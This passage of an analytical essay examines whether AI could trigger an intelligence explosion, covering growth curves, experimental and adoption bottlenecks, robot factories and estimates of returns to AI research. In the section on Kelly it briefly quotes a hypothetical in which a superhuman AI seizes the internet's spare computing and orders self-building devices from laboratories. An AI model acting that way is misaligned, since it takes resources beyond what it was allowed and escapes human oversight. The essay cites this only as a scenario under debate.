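World population is the best example. The economist Michael Kremer argued that for most of history, more people produced more inventions, and better technology fed more people. This feedback gives hyperbolic growth. In 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a hyperbola to population estimates for the previous two thousand years, and found that the curve became infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026. Growth peaked at about 2% a year in the late 1960s and then slowed as birth rates fell. There are now a little over eight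 billion people.

The hyperbola described centuries of accelerating population growth that an exponential would have missed, but the date it gave for an infinite population was worthless. Nothing in the equation suggested that the acceleration would end because people chose to have fewer children, long before population reached any physical limit such as space or food.

### The law of accelerating returns

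Kurzweil's argument requires exponential growth to last for decades, but not to become infinite. He expects it to last because, as he argues in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, exponential growth is "a feature of any evolutionary process", and he treats technology as one of these processes.

According to the law, as Sandberg describes it, each stage of technology supplies the methods for creating the next, so progress is exponential. People also invest more in a technology as it becomes more cost-effective, so the growth rate itself rises. When a method reaches its limits, another replaces it, as transistors replaced vacuum tubes.

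In *Singular Simplicity* (2008), the philosopher Alfred Nordmann doubts that progress has accelerated at all. His grandmother, who lived from the 1880s to the 1960s, saw the arrival of electric light, telephones, cars, aircraft, antibiotics and nuclear power. Nordmann, born in 1956, thought the inventions of his own lifetime had made much less difference. Several of his readers objected that a list of inventions is a subjective measure, but the lists of milestones that supporters of the law use are subjective too.

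Nordmann's better argument is that people extend Moore's law, which describes computer chips, to fields where nobody has shown that it applies. In 2002 people could send a computer two bits a minute directly from the brain. Four years later they could send 40 bits a minute, or about five letters. Enthusiasts concluded that by 2020 sending text this way would be as fast as speech. Nordmann replied that they had ignored the great concentration it takes to send each bit.

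The forecast was wrong, but the limit Nordmann named did not hold either. In 2023 two research teams reported implants that decoded the attempted speech of paralysed patients at 62 and 78 words a minute, up to about half the speed of conversation. They got around the problem by reading a different signal. Although this did not happen on schedule, it fits Kurzweil's idea that a new method replaces an exhausted one.

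Felten objects that exponential growth alone doesn't make a quantity special, since most economies grow exponentially too. An exponential curve also has no point at which it suddenly takes off. The "knee" it seems to have moves when we change the scale of the graph.

Kurzweil accepts that the curve is smooth, but he sees a turning point in its effects. When the Arpanet, the forerunner of the internet, grew from 10,000 computers to 80,000, only a few thousand people cared. Ten years later, the network again grew eightfold, from 10 million computers to 80 million, and transformed society. This is a reasonable answer to Felten, though it shows only that exponential growth matters while it lasts.

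### Modis and the S-curve

The physicist Theodore Modis argues that exponential growth can't last long enough to produce a singularity. In *There Will Be No Singularity* (2011), he states that every exponential curve in a real growth process is the early part of an S-curve, in which the speed of growth is proportional both to the growth already achieved and to the growth still to come. For example, a popular new product sells faster as more owners tell their friends about it, and then more slowly as fewer people are left without one.

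In *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, Modis (2012) tries to calculate how much growth is left. When an S-curve reaches 13% of its ceiling, the matching exponential is already about 15% above it. Because that difference is easy to see, Modis places Kurzweil's knee no later than this point. He also argues that a process can't seriously affect society until it reaches roughly a tenth of its ceiling. For US oil production, he puts the knee in the early 1930s, at 7% of the ceiling. Combining his examples, he concludes that the ceiling is at most about 14 times the level at the knee, and that this is too little growth for a singularity.

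The weak step is the claim that a process must reach a tenth of its ceiling before it can matter. At 1% of the ceiling, an S-curve and the matching exponential differ by only 1%, so the data hardly show where the ceiling is. If an exponential fits well, the ceiling is probably far away, but we can't tell how far. Computers also changed society when chips were far below their limits. Intel's Pentium Pro of 1995 had 5.5 million transistors, and people were already using the web. In 2012 Modis allowed for at most another eightfold rise in the number of transistors. Intel's largest processor that year had 3.1 billion, which put the limit at about 25 billion. Nvidia's H100 has 80 billion, although it is a bigger chip of a different kind.

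According to Modis, Kurzweil admits that his exponentials will eventually become S-curves, but only after the singularity. Until then, Kurzweil expects each small S-curve to give way to another. Modis replies that the small curves together form a larger S-curve, which must level off too. Modis is right, but the argument depends on where the larger curve levels off, and physical limits on computing leave room for growth by many more powers of ten than he allows.

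Kurzweil's position also has a gap. In his reply to Kelly, he agreed that one may extend an exponential trend only after checking that new methods will be available to support it. Somebody has to check this in each case, so the law of accelerating returns can't guarantee that growth will continue.

### How well do S-curves predict the future?

Modis made forecasts that we can now check. He wrote in his chapter that internet use had already reached its ceiling in the United States, at 72% of the population, and would not rise much above 67% in the European Union. He predicted that it would grow from 18% to a ceiling of 33% in the rest of the world in ten years. He expected a decade of slow growth before another S-curve might begin.

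More than 90% of people in the United States and the European Union now use the internet. By 2022, around 60% of people elsewhere were online, nearly twice Modis's ceiling. He had said that poorer countries would eventually need better infrastructure to go online in large numbers, but cheap smartphones and mobile networks brought them online without the long pause he expected.

He also predicted that US economic growth would slow progressively from 2013. It has averaged about 2.5% a year since then, higher than in the dozen years before.

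An S-curve worked better for AIDS deaths. Modis fitted one to data up to 1988, when many people feared unlimited growth, and the curve levelled off at 2.3% of all US deaths. Later figures followed it until about 1995, when deaths began to fall as treatment improved. An S-curve can therefore forecast well, but Modis's record shows that fitting one to past data does not reliably find the ceiling.

Twenty years after he first plotted the milestones of history, Modis again compared an exponential with an S-curve in *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*. The exponential trend had predicted milestones for 2008, 2015 and 2018, but he saw none. His S-curve puts the next one at around 2033, possibly a cluster of advances in AI, robotics, nanotechnology and bioengineering. He takes this as confirmation that there will be no singularity.

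Someone else might consider the 2017 neural-network design behind modern chatbots a milestone. Modis's test still counts against anyone who simply extends a chart of milestones into the future. It counts less against Kurzweil, who in 2006 called such an extension of one of his own charts "utterly invalid".

People have made the same mistake with AI. *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (a sigmoid is an S-curve), a 2026 post on the blog *Astral Codex Ten*, describes how a team from the Wharton business school fitted several curves to METR's time horizons early that year. The team predicted that progress would soon flatten, but the next model was well above the team's curve. *All exponentials are eventually s curves*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, argues that forecasts of when a trend will flatten are usually far off unless there is a good reason to expect a limit at a particular point.

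### What a speed limit rules out

The skeptics' objection refutes any claim that a real process will become infinitely fast. It also refutes any date calculated by finding where a curve for population or computing becomes infinite, because that date depends on the part of the model that is certain to be wrong.

The objection does not refute Good's intelligence explosion, because rapid progress is possible without infinite speed. Ord imagines a world where AI makes research ten times faster and changes nothing else. The growth curve would keep its old shape, with no acceleration after the initial jump, but people would get a decade of progress every year. They would have a tenth of the time to notice and correct mistakes.

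Accelerating growth doesn't have to reach infinity either. Ord imagines a capability that grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the third. If the rate kept climbing by ten percentage points a month, capability would rise about 310-fold in the first year but remain finite on every later date. Observers couldn't tell from that year's data whether capability would ever become infinite, because that depends on later generation times.

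The length of the shortest possible generation matters much more to a forecast. In the version of Solomonoff's model with a one-month floor, computers become a million times faster in a little over five years. With a floor of one year per doubling, the same speedup takes 21 years, and with a floor of two years it takes 40. To show that AI progress will be slow, skeptics therefore need evidence that generations will stay long, not just that they can't shrink to zero.

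## How fast can inventions be tested, built and adopted?

Skeptics can look for evidence that progress will stay slow in laboratories, building sites and offices. Faster thinking by a machine doesn't make cells divide faster or concrete set sooner. In *Thinkism*, Kelly rejects the belief that intelligence alone can solve problems, which he calls "thinkism".

Kelly thinks superhuman AI could exist by 2045, Kurzweil's date, or long before, but that "not much" would happen the next day. He quotes an account that predicts a different outcome, in which the AI takes over the internet's spare computing power within hours, works out how to design proteins a few hours later, and emails orders to laboratories. Two days later the proteins arrive by courier and assemble themselves into a device that builds better devices.

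His first example is ageing. Nobody can find out how a cell ages by reading every paper about it, because the papers don't contain enough data. That takes more experiments, and experiments on living cells take days, months or years. His second example is particle physics, where he thinks physicists a thousand times smarter would learn nothing new without a collider. The Higgs boson fits his argument, because theorists predicted it in 1964 but experimenters found it only in 2012, after the European laboratory CERN had built the Large Hadron Collider.

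Kelly underestimates what people can still learn from old data. In 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold learned to predict the shapes of most natural proteins from their chemical sequences, a problem biologists had worked on for fifty years. It learned from about 170,000 shapes that experimenters had already measured. Those experiments were necessary, but once the data existed, the missing step was a kind of thinking.

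### What limits the returns to intelligence?

Amodei gave a fuller list of limits in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, which shares its title with the account of Kurzweil's forecasts mentioned earlier. He imagines millions of copies of an AI system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and works ten to a hundred times as fast as a person. Even they would often have to wait for something else, just as an air force that has run out of planes gains little from more pilots. He names five such limits:

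- The outside world has its own speed. Cells and animals take time to grow, and many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones.
- Data may be missing. Amodei agrees with Kelly that particle physicists have plenty of theories and too few measurements to choose between them.
- Some systems are chaotic, so small errors grow quickly. If the error in a weather forecast doubled every two days, measurements a thousand times as accurate would extend the forecast by only 20 days.
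- People impose limits through laws, habits and fears. Amodei's examples include nuclear power and supersonic flight, which work but which people use much less than they could.
- Physical laws set absolute limits, such as the speed of light.

He expects all but the last to loosen with time. For example, an AI system might develop tests on cells that replace tests on live animals, or help build a bigger collider.

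For biology, Amodei guesses that such systems would fit the next 50 to 100 years of progress into five to ten. He argues that about one major discovery a year, usually a new tool or technique, drives more than half of progress in the field. A small number of people make these discoveries, often the same people repeatedly, which suggests that skill matters more than luck. Many of the discoveries also come years after they become possible. Biologists had known since the 1980s about CRISPR, a part of the bacterial immune system, but took another 25 years to realize they could use it to edit genes. Amodei thinks AI could raise the rate of such discoveries at least tenfold. But he is very skeptical that a century of progress could fit into one year, because some experiments have to be done in sequence.

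Amodei's examples are all discoveries that succeeded, so they can't show how many good ideas failed for lack of data. He also runs a company that sells AI. The economist Tyler Cowen, in *Dario Amodei on AI and the optimistic scenario* (2024), agreed with much of Amodei's essay but expected slower progress, because he thinks human imperfections and existing laws limit it more than Amodei thinks they do.

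### Amdahl's law and a ten-year drug programme

In 1967 the computer engineer Gene Amdahl pointed out that speeding up one part of a job has a limited effect on the whole. If a part takes up a share *p* of the total time and becomes *s* times as fast, the whole job becomes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*).

Suppose a drug programme takes ten years. Scientists spend three of them thinking, which includes choosing a target in the body, designing a molecule and analysing results. They spend the other seven growing cells, treating animals and following patients, so *p* is 0.3.

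| Speed of thinking | Length of the programme | Speed-up of the whole |
|---|---|---|
| Today's | 10 years | 1 |
| 2 times | 8.5 years | 1.18 |
| 10 times | 7.3 years | 1.37 |
| 100 times | 7.03 years | 1.42 |
| Unlimited | 7 years | 1.43 |

Going from a hundredfold speed-up of thinking to unlimited speed saves 11 days. These numbers are invented, but the American company Moderna's work on a COVID-19 vaccine in 2020 was close to the example in the last row. Moderna designed the vaccine within two days after the virus's genetic sequence was published in January, and the US regulator authorized it in December. A machine that designed it instantly would have saved at most two days out of eleven months.

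AI has already shortened the discovery stage of some drug programmes. Insilico Medicine used AI to choose a target and design a molecule for a lung disease, and had a candidate drug after about 18 months. It published the results of a 71-patient trial in 2025, roughly six years after the project began, and larger trials are still to come.

Naam pointed to the longer record of drug development in *Is It Time to Give Up on the Singularity?*, a debate with the writer George Dvorsky. The number of new drugs per billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, halved about every nine years between 1950 and 2010. This trend is called "Eroom's law", after Moore's law spelled backwards. Computers became vastly better over the same period, which suggests that computing was not the bottleneck. But regulators also became stricter, and each new drug had to compete with a growing stock of good old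 ones. The decline also seems to have stopped around 2010.

### How long do things take now?

Amdahl's law takes the other seven years as fixed. Whether they are depends on what causes the delay.

The Biotechnology Innovation Organization, a trade association, calculated that successful drugs in the 2010s took an average of 10.5 years to get from the start of human trials to approval. Chip factories are quicker to build. John VerWey of Georgetown University found that those built between 1990 and 2020 took an average of 682 days from the start of construction to production. The blogger daveshap reports waits of five to seven years to connect a large data centre to the power grid in the United States. A blog is weak evidence, but the figure is plausible, since researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found that power plants completed in 2023 had typically taken about five years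 from requesting a connection to starting operation.

The speed at which AI itself is adopted varies by field. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, coding assistants became widespread among software developers within one to four years of release. Medical systems that diagnose as well as humans in research often need another three to five years for approval, training and integration into hospitals.

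| Process | Typical time | A faster case |
|---|---|---|
| Human trials and approval of a drug | 10.5 years | 9 months (Moderna's vaccine) |
| Building a chip factory | 22 months | 19 months (average in Japan) |
| Connecting a large US data centre to the grid | 5–7 years | 4 months to build and start one with the help of gas turbines (xAI's Colossus) |
| Spread of coding assistants among developers | 1–4 years | – |
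| Medical AI, from research success to wide use | 3–5 years | – |

Some of the delays in Moderna's vaccine trial came from biology. The company gave 30,000 volunteers two doses of vaccine or placebo, 28 days apart, then waited for some of them to catch the virus. The final count was 196 cases, 185 of them in the placebo group. The trial took about four months and would have taken longer if the virus had been rarer. Moderna saved time over an ordinary programme mostly through money and procedure. The US government paid for factories before anyone knew whether the vaccine worked, and regulators read the data as they came in.

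Most drugs could not be developed that fast even with unlimited money. A vaccine's effect shows within weeks of exposure to the virus, but a trial of a drug meant to slow Alzheimer's disease has to last long enough for patients to get worse.

The time it takes to build a chip factory also depends partly on local conditions. VerWey found that the average in the United States rose from 665 days in the 1990s to 918 in the 2010s, an increase that the laws of physics cannot explain because they did not change. The wait for a grid connection consists mostly of studies, permits and queues for equipment. The AI company xAI got its Colossus data centre running in 122 days partly because it brought in mobile gas turbines instead of waiting for a full connection.

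Delays set by law can be as hard to remove as delays set by nature, and some are worth keeping. In the early 1960s an American regulator, Frances Kelsey, refused to approve the sedative thalidomide without better evidence that it was safe. In other countries, the drug caused severe birth defects in about 10,000 children. A superhuman AI might have predicted the harm, but regulators would still have had to decide whether to trust the prediction.

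### Parallel experiments, simulation and better choices

Amdahl's law limits how soon a single programme can finish, but not how many programmes can run at once. If a laboratory starts a hundred seven-year programmes every year, it waits seven years for the first results and then gets a hundred sets every year. Amodei's forecast relies on running programmes in parallel. He thinks many of the major discoveries, perhaps most, are independent, so AI systems could pursue them at the same time.

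A bigger trial can sometimes replace a longer one, though it costs more. Suppose 2% of a group of 70-year-olds die each year, and a drug would prevent a fifth of those deaths. If 2,000 people took the drug and 2,000 took a placebo, researchers would expect 32 deaths against 40 in the first year, a difference that could easily be chance. They would need about ten years to be confident that the drug worked. With 20,000 people in each group, they would expect 320 deaths against 400, and one year would be enough. But if the drug works only when people start taking it at 40, or causes cancer after 15 years, a one-year trial won't show that, however many people take part.

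Simulation can replace some experiments. Boeing tested 77 wing designs in wind tunnels for its 767, which entered service in 1982, but only 11 for the 787, because computer simulations had ruled out most of the bad ones. Yet the 787 took more than seven years to go from launch to service, compared with about four for the 767. Much of the 787's delay came from suppliers and manufacturing.

Kelly accepts that simulations can run very fast, but he objects that people have to test them against real cells, and those tests take as long as ever. This is true of new predictions, but the data to check some others may already exist. For example, researchers could check a liver model against decades of past drug trials in an afternoon. The model would then be reliable for drugs similar to those in the trials, but less so for really new ones.

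Choosing better drugs to test can save the most time, because it reduces the number of attempts. About 8% of drugs that enter human trials are approved. A team that tested one drug at a time would need 12 or 13 attempts on average, which would take nearly 40 years at three years each. If better judgment raised the success rate to 50%, the team would need two attempts on average, or six years, even though each attempt would still take three years.

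Drugs that work better are easier to test, because the number of patients a trial needs falls with the square of the drug's effect. By a common rule of thumb, each group needs about 16/*d*² people, where *d* is the drug's effect divided by the natural variation between patients. A *d* of 0.2 requires 400 people per group, while a *d* of 0.8 requires 25. Amodei attributes much of the slowness of trials to drugs that barely work. He expects an AI-designed drug to take about a year from start to finish.

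So far there is little evidence that AI systems have this kind of judgment, and METR's failure to get useful test designs from them is a bad sign. Choosing which of a thousand molecules to put into patients may be easier, since past trials provide examples to learn from. But nobody has yet measured the ability AI would need to cut the number of attempts from 12 to two.

### AI as normal technology

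In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that slow adoption will limit the effects of AI more than slow invention will. They use "normal" to mean comparable to electricity or the internet. They distinguish four stages, each with its own speed limits: researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, individuals learn to use the products, and finally organizations and laws change to suit them.

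Electric motors show why adoption takes so long. Power stations opened in the United States in the early 1880s, but electricity didn't supply half of the power in American factories until around 1920. Many owners first replaced a steam engine with one large motor and changed nothing else, so they gained little. The big gains came when they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the building around the flow of work.

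In a follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor stress that "deployment is not diffusion". A company can give hundreds of millions of people access to a new AI system overnight, but they may not use it. Almost a year after ChatGPT offered models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of its users chose one on any given day. A survey found that most American doctors used AI, but that figure included dictation. Only 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis, up from 11% the year before.

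They also explain why AI may save less time than people expect. Earlier technologies have already sped up the easy parts of many jobs, so the parts that are still slow tend to be limited by regulation or other outside constraints. In Amdahl's terms, *p* is small. An AI system can't overcome such bottlenecks by improving its own design, which is why Narayanan and Kapoor don't think recursive self-improvement will lead to superintelligence. They concede in a footnote that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if recursive self-improvement happens.

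Some of the guide's evidence has dated quickly. It reports that ChatGPT grew only from 100 million to 200 million users in the year after its first two months, but OpenAI reported about 700 million weekly users in August 2025, a month before the guide appeared. The 1% figure also changed within days of the release of GPT-5, which chose the reasoning model automatically. That single product update removed a delay caused by a confusing menu.

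Narayanan and Kapoor's later essays apply the argument to particular jobs. Their *At a glance* lists 2026 pieces on why AI won't replace software engineers and won't automatically make legal services cheaper. In a July 2026 interview, *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, Narayanan still expected AI to transform the economy over decades rather than months or years.

Kapoor and Narayanan make an exception for misuse. In May 2026 they wrote that attackers can do harm without waiting for any organization to adopt AI. A hospital may take years to adopt an AI system that a criminal can use against it on the day the system is released.

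### Is adoption fast or slow?

In its Economic Index report, Anthropic (2025) calls the speed of AI adoption unprecedented. It says that 40% of US employees used AI at work, twice the share two years earlier, and that AI reached in two years the level of adoption the internet reached in about five. Narayanan, in slides for a World Bank conference, also reports that 40% of US adults use generative AI, but for only 0.5–3.5% of working hours. The two claims are compatible because Anthropic counts people and Narayanan counts hours, which matter more for the economy.

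Firms have adopted AI more slowly than individuals. *The emerging AI 'revolution tranquille' in America* (2025) finds that adoption was still concentrated in a small minority of US firms, mostly large ones or those in fields such as information technology, while construction and small businesses lagged. The Indian Express' *Tech leaders are all in on AI. The public, not so much* cites a large survey in which 80% of firms reported that AI had no effect on productivity or employment. In the last quarter of 2025, 38% of employees told Gallup that their workplace had integrated AI, almost the same share as in the previous quarter.

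Even people who sell AI have noticed how slowly it is spreading. The same article quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who said in early 2026 that the spread of AI felt "sort of surprisingly slow" given what was possible. Outlook India's *AI’s Real Test Is Diffusion, Not Disruption* (2026) reports Amodei saying that even if AI stopped improving, its economic impact "could be much greater than it is". He blamed the gap on friction inside companies, uncertain rules and institutional inertia. In November the historian of technology Lee Vinsel went further in *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption* (2026), calling the way people are adopting generative AI "the most normal way imaginable".

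*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) gives two possible explanations for flat productivity figures. Adoption may be slow, or firms may be at the bottom of a "productivity J-curve", as the owners of early electric factories would have been when they saw little benefit. A firm that reorganizes around a new technology first spends time and money on training and redesign, so its measured productivity stalls or falls before it rises.

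The main reply to Narayanan and Kapoor is that a capable enough AI system could speed up its own adoption. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* attributes this view to the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. Firms had to redesign their factories around electric motors, but they would not need to reorganize before using an AI system that learned on the job like a new employee, because it could adapt to their existing software, meetings and habits. Firms hire people within weeks, and remote workers need no new building.

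The investment firm Citadel Securities disagrees. In a note relayed by *Recursive technology, non-recursive adoption, and Schumpeterian displacement* (2026), it argues that a technology's ability to improve itself doesn't mean its adoption will speed itself up. The reply about new employees seems stronger for tasks that a remote worker can do alone, and weaker where somebody has to take legal responsibility. A hospital can't let a new surgeon operate without a licence, however quickly she learns. AI can also spread through new companies. If a company built around AI does the work more cheaply, it can take customers from firms that never adopted AI, though it still has to win those customers' trust and obey the same laws.

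None of this prevents anyone from building superhuman AI, because a laboratory can train its next system before hospitals or law firms adopt the last one, and it can run many of its experiments entirely on computers. However, *Lab vs. Life*, an analysis of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, suggests that slow adoption would also slow AI development if systems can learn some skills only from real-world use.

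### Robots that build robots

A faster physical economy would shorten many of the delays that come from a lack of workers, equipment or buildings. In *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of the research organization Forethought estimate how fast it could grow in three stages:

1. AI systems direct human workers, for example through headsets that tell them what to do next. Davidson and Hadshar think this could raise physical output tenfold within a few years.
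2. Robots replace the human workers, and robot factories build more robot factories. With today's physical technology, they estimate that the whole system could copy itself about once a year.
3. Very small machines assemble products from individual molecules. These might copy themselves within days or weeks.

The estimate for robot factories compares what an industry is worth with what it makes in a year. Suppose each $100 of factories and robots makes $70 of new factories and robots a year, after replacing whatever wears out. If all the new ones are used to make more, and start work at once, the stock doubles in about a year. Forethought later made a more detailed estimate from input-output tables, which record how much each industry buys from the others. Assuming free labour, it also found that the stock would double roughly every year, even with cautious assumptions and heavy regulation.

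Construction time makes a large difference to such estimates. If a new factory takes *T* years to build before it produces anything, the growth rate *g* is the solution of

*g* = *a* × e^(−*gT*),

where *a* is the yearly output per dollar of existing plant, 0.7 in this example. With a construction time of two years, close to VerWey's average for chip factories, *g* is about 0.35 and doubling takes two years instead of one. If the factories became ten times as productive, the doubling time would fall to about five weeks with no construction delay, but only to eight or nine months with it.

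Davidson and Hadshar base their case for faster growth partly on experience curves, in which costs fall by a steady percentage each time total production doubles, and partly on how fast living things multiply. In good conditions, *E. coli* bacteria double in about 20 minutes, duckweed in a day or two, and fruit flies in a few days. Davidson and MacAskill's *When will AI transform the physical world?* discusses both the case for an economy that doubles every week and the natural resources that might limit it.

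These organisms prove that physics allows a complicated object to copy itself in less than a year. But a fruit fly contains no steel or computer chips, and it grows on food that other organisms have made. A robot economy would have to mine, refine and transport its own materials, so the one-year estimate seems much better supported than the one-week estimate.

Annual doubling has a precedent in a single industry. The United States built about 6,000 aircraft in 1940 and 96,000 in 1944, which is four doublings in four years. It did this by taking workers, metal and factories from other uses, which the whole economy can't do.

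Current trends are much slower than that. The International Federation of Robotics counted about 4.7 million industrial robots at work in 2024, 9% more than the year before. At that rate, the number doubles about every eight years. Value added per American construction worker was about 40% lower in 2020 than in 1970, despite fifty years of better computers. Mounk, who interviewed Narayanan, recalls a technologist who pointed at a field in 2017 and said that robots would be building skyscrapers there within eighteen months, but California still has a housing shortage nine years later.

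Davidson and Hadshar can reply that their forecast begins only when AI can do all the thinking and robots can do the manual work, and neither condition holds yet. But Forethought also argues that competition makes it hard for any country to hold growth down, and we can already partly test that. Governments and companies are competing fiercely over AI, yet large American data centres still reportedly wait five to seven years to connect to the grid. Some companies have avoided the wait by generating their own power, though clinical trials are harder to avoid.

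## Is AI research speeding itself up, and what holds it back?

AI research is the hardest case for skeptics who argue from speed limits, because most of it happens inside computers. A researcher can test a new way of training a neural network by writing and running code, without growing cells or waiting for a permit. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, add that a company can put an improved AI system to work on its own research almost immediately, whereas better chips usually take years of manufacturing and construction. They therefore focus on an intelligence explosion driven by software alone.

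Software has improved quickly even with people doing most of the work. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that better algorithms cut the computing needed to match GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or a factor of about 2.5 a year.

Thinking may also take up a larger share of the time in AI research than in drug development, so Amdahl's law would allow a larger speed-up. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic as saying that its Claude sessions spend around 80% of their time waiting for human input. Without the wait, those sessions would finish five times as fast, but research also includes long training runs that the sessions can't speed up.

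AI could also speed up research because it can be copied. Chan and colleagues estimate that once AI systems match expert researchers at today's running costs, a single leading company could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, compared with the thousands such companies employ now.

### Eighteen times as many chip researchers

More researchers do not guarantee faster progress, because the easy discoveries come first. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) found that doubling the density of computer chips on schedule now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. According to an earlier version of the paper, reported in The Register's *Boffins fear we might be running out of ideas* (2017), research productivity in the chip industry falls by about 6.8% a year, so it halves roughly every ten years. Bloom and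 colleagues also found declines in every other area they studied.

These figures are less discouraging for an intelligence explosion than they seem. The eighteenfold rise in researchers took place from 1971 to 2014. If chip density doubled every two years in that period, it doubled about 21 times, and each doubling needed only about 14% more researchers than the last. If a chip twice as dense could run twice as many artificial researchers, their number would have grown much faster than the number needed. Nobody could turn chips into researchers then, and each new generation of chips still needed a new factory. But a decline in research productivity does not by itself rule out an intelligence explosion, which depends on whether each improvement adds more research capacity than the next one requires.

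### Thorstad's case and the replies

Philosopher David Thorstad's *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024) disputes the claim that self-improving AI systems will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human. He argues that supporters have not justified the growth this requires, and that we should consider the claim unlikely until they do.

Riley Harris, who summarized the paper for the Effective Altruism Forum, lists Thorstad's reasons: ideas get harder to find, any of the many components AI progress depends on could hold up the rest, and resources and physical laws set limits. Thorstad also cites a study by Neil Thompson and colleagues, who found that exponential improvements in hardware brought only linear gains in chess, Go, weather prediction, protein folding and oil reservoir modelling. The number of transistors on the best chips grew by a factor of about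 33 million between 1972 and 2022, without a matching increase in computers' intelligence.

Thorstad then examines two arguments for an intelligence explosion. Chalmers proposed that an increase in intelligence always brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. His evidence was that Alan Turing, who was somewhat better at design than the average person, could design a computer, while the average person could design almost nothing of importance. Thorstad replies that this shows at most that the proposal holds at one level of intelligence, whereas an explosion requires it to hold at every higher level too. Bostrom's evidence was that hardware capacity doubled every 18 months under roughly constant design effort. Thorstad is more convincing here, because that effort actually rose eighteenfold.

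In the comments under Harris's summary, one critic objected that standard models of economic growth predict hyperbolic growth even with strong diminishing returns, if AI can do most human work and the proceeds can pay for more AI. A defender of the paper answered that Thorstad only asked for a strong argument to overcome diminishing returns and never called them decisive. Another critic thought that researchers could get around most bottlenecks. A company short of data, for example, could look for algorithms that learn more from less, or use computing power to generate new data.

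Thorstad's point about linear gains is his weakest, because whether progress looks linear depends on the scale. For example, when a chess player's rating rises linearly, the odds of beating a fixed opponent rise exponentially. A feedback loop also requires better AI systems to make research sufficiently more productive, not intelligence to rise in proportion to hardware. Economists can try to measure that gain in productivity.

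### How much progress does more research buy?

The key number is the return to research, which is how many times software efficiency doubles each time research effort doubles. In the growth model described earlier, it is λ divided by β.

In that model, AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of chips, so each doubling of efficiency also doubles the research they can do. Progress then accelerates if the return is above 1 and fades if it is below 1.

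Chan and colleagues cite Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, who used historical data from three subfields of AI research to estimate the return and found central values between 1.2 and 1.9. If the return stayed that high and no bottleneck appeared, AI progress would become ten times as fast within about a year and a half of full automation.

Cunningham and colleagues use a lower value, 1. They estimate the return by dividing the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research effort, and they assume that efficiency and effort both triple each year. Published estimates of efficiency growth vary widely. The table applies Cunningham and colleagues' method to several of the estimates they collect, still assuming that research effort triples each year.

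| Yearly gain in software efficiency | What the estimate covers | Return to research |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | Initial training of small models | 0.37 |
| 2.5 times | Initial training of the largest models | 0.83 |
| 3 times | Initial training | 1.00 |
| 3.5 times | All stages of development | 1.14 |
| 10 times | All stages of development | 2.10 |

Estimates of the return to research range from far too low for an intelligence explosion to more than twice as high as one would require. The data on efficiency are especially poor after 2024 because companies stopped publishing how much computing power they use for training.

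Hans Gundlach and colleagues found that many algorithmic improvements help mainly at large scale. If so, some of the progress that people credit to better ideas happened because companies kept buying more chips, and it might stop if the number of chips stayed fixed. But companies may have found these improvements because they were planning to build larger models. With a fixed supply of chips, they would have had more reason to look for improvements that didn't require more chips.

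### Can researchers replace computing power?

An AI system that does research still has to test its ideas, and tests use computing power. If a laboratory gets a thousand times as many researchers but no more chips, it may have a thousand times as many ideas to test on the same machines.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to find out how far researchers and computing can replace each other. They describe research effort *F* with a standard formula from economics, shown here with equal weights:

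*F* = (½ *K*^((σ−1)/σ) + ½ *L*^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

*K* is the computing available for research, and *L* is the research labour done by people or AI systems. The exponent contains σ, the elasticity of substitution. If labour becomes 1% more expensive relative to computing, a cost-conscious company raises its computing per researcher by σ per cent. The two inputs are substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1. The table shows what happens when *L* grows and *K* stays at 1.

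| Research labour | Research effort if σ is 0.5 | Research effort if σ is 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1.8 | 4.3 |
| 100 | 1.98 | 30 |
| 1,000,000 | 2.00 | About 250,000 |

If the inputs are complements, even unlimited labour only doubles research effort in this example. A software explosion would then require ideas to become easier to find so quickly that a fixed number of human researchers could set it off. Whitfill and Wu find that fairly implausible.

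They estimated σ from the spending of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Their 27 observations each cover one company in one year. They collected data on staff numbers, wages, chip rental prices and training compute, and looked at how the ratio of computing to staff changed as wages rose relative to the price of computing.

In the simpler of their two models, *K* is raw computing power. Computing became much cheaper relative to labour, and the companies bought so much more of it that labour's share of costs fell. This gives a σ of 2.58, so computing and labour are strong substitutes.

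Their alternative model replaces raw computing with the number of experiments a company can run at close to the size of its newest models. Those models grew so fast that such an experiment became more expensive relative to wages, even as computing itself got cheaper. Labour's share of costs still fell, so companies spent a larger share on experiments as the relative price of experiments rose, which is what happens when two inputs are complements. The estimated elasticity of substitution is −0.10. The theory does not allow a negative value, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

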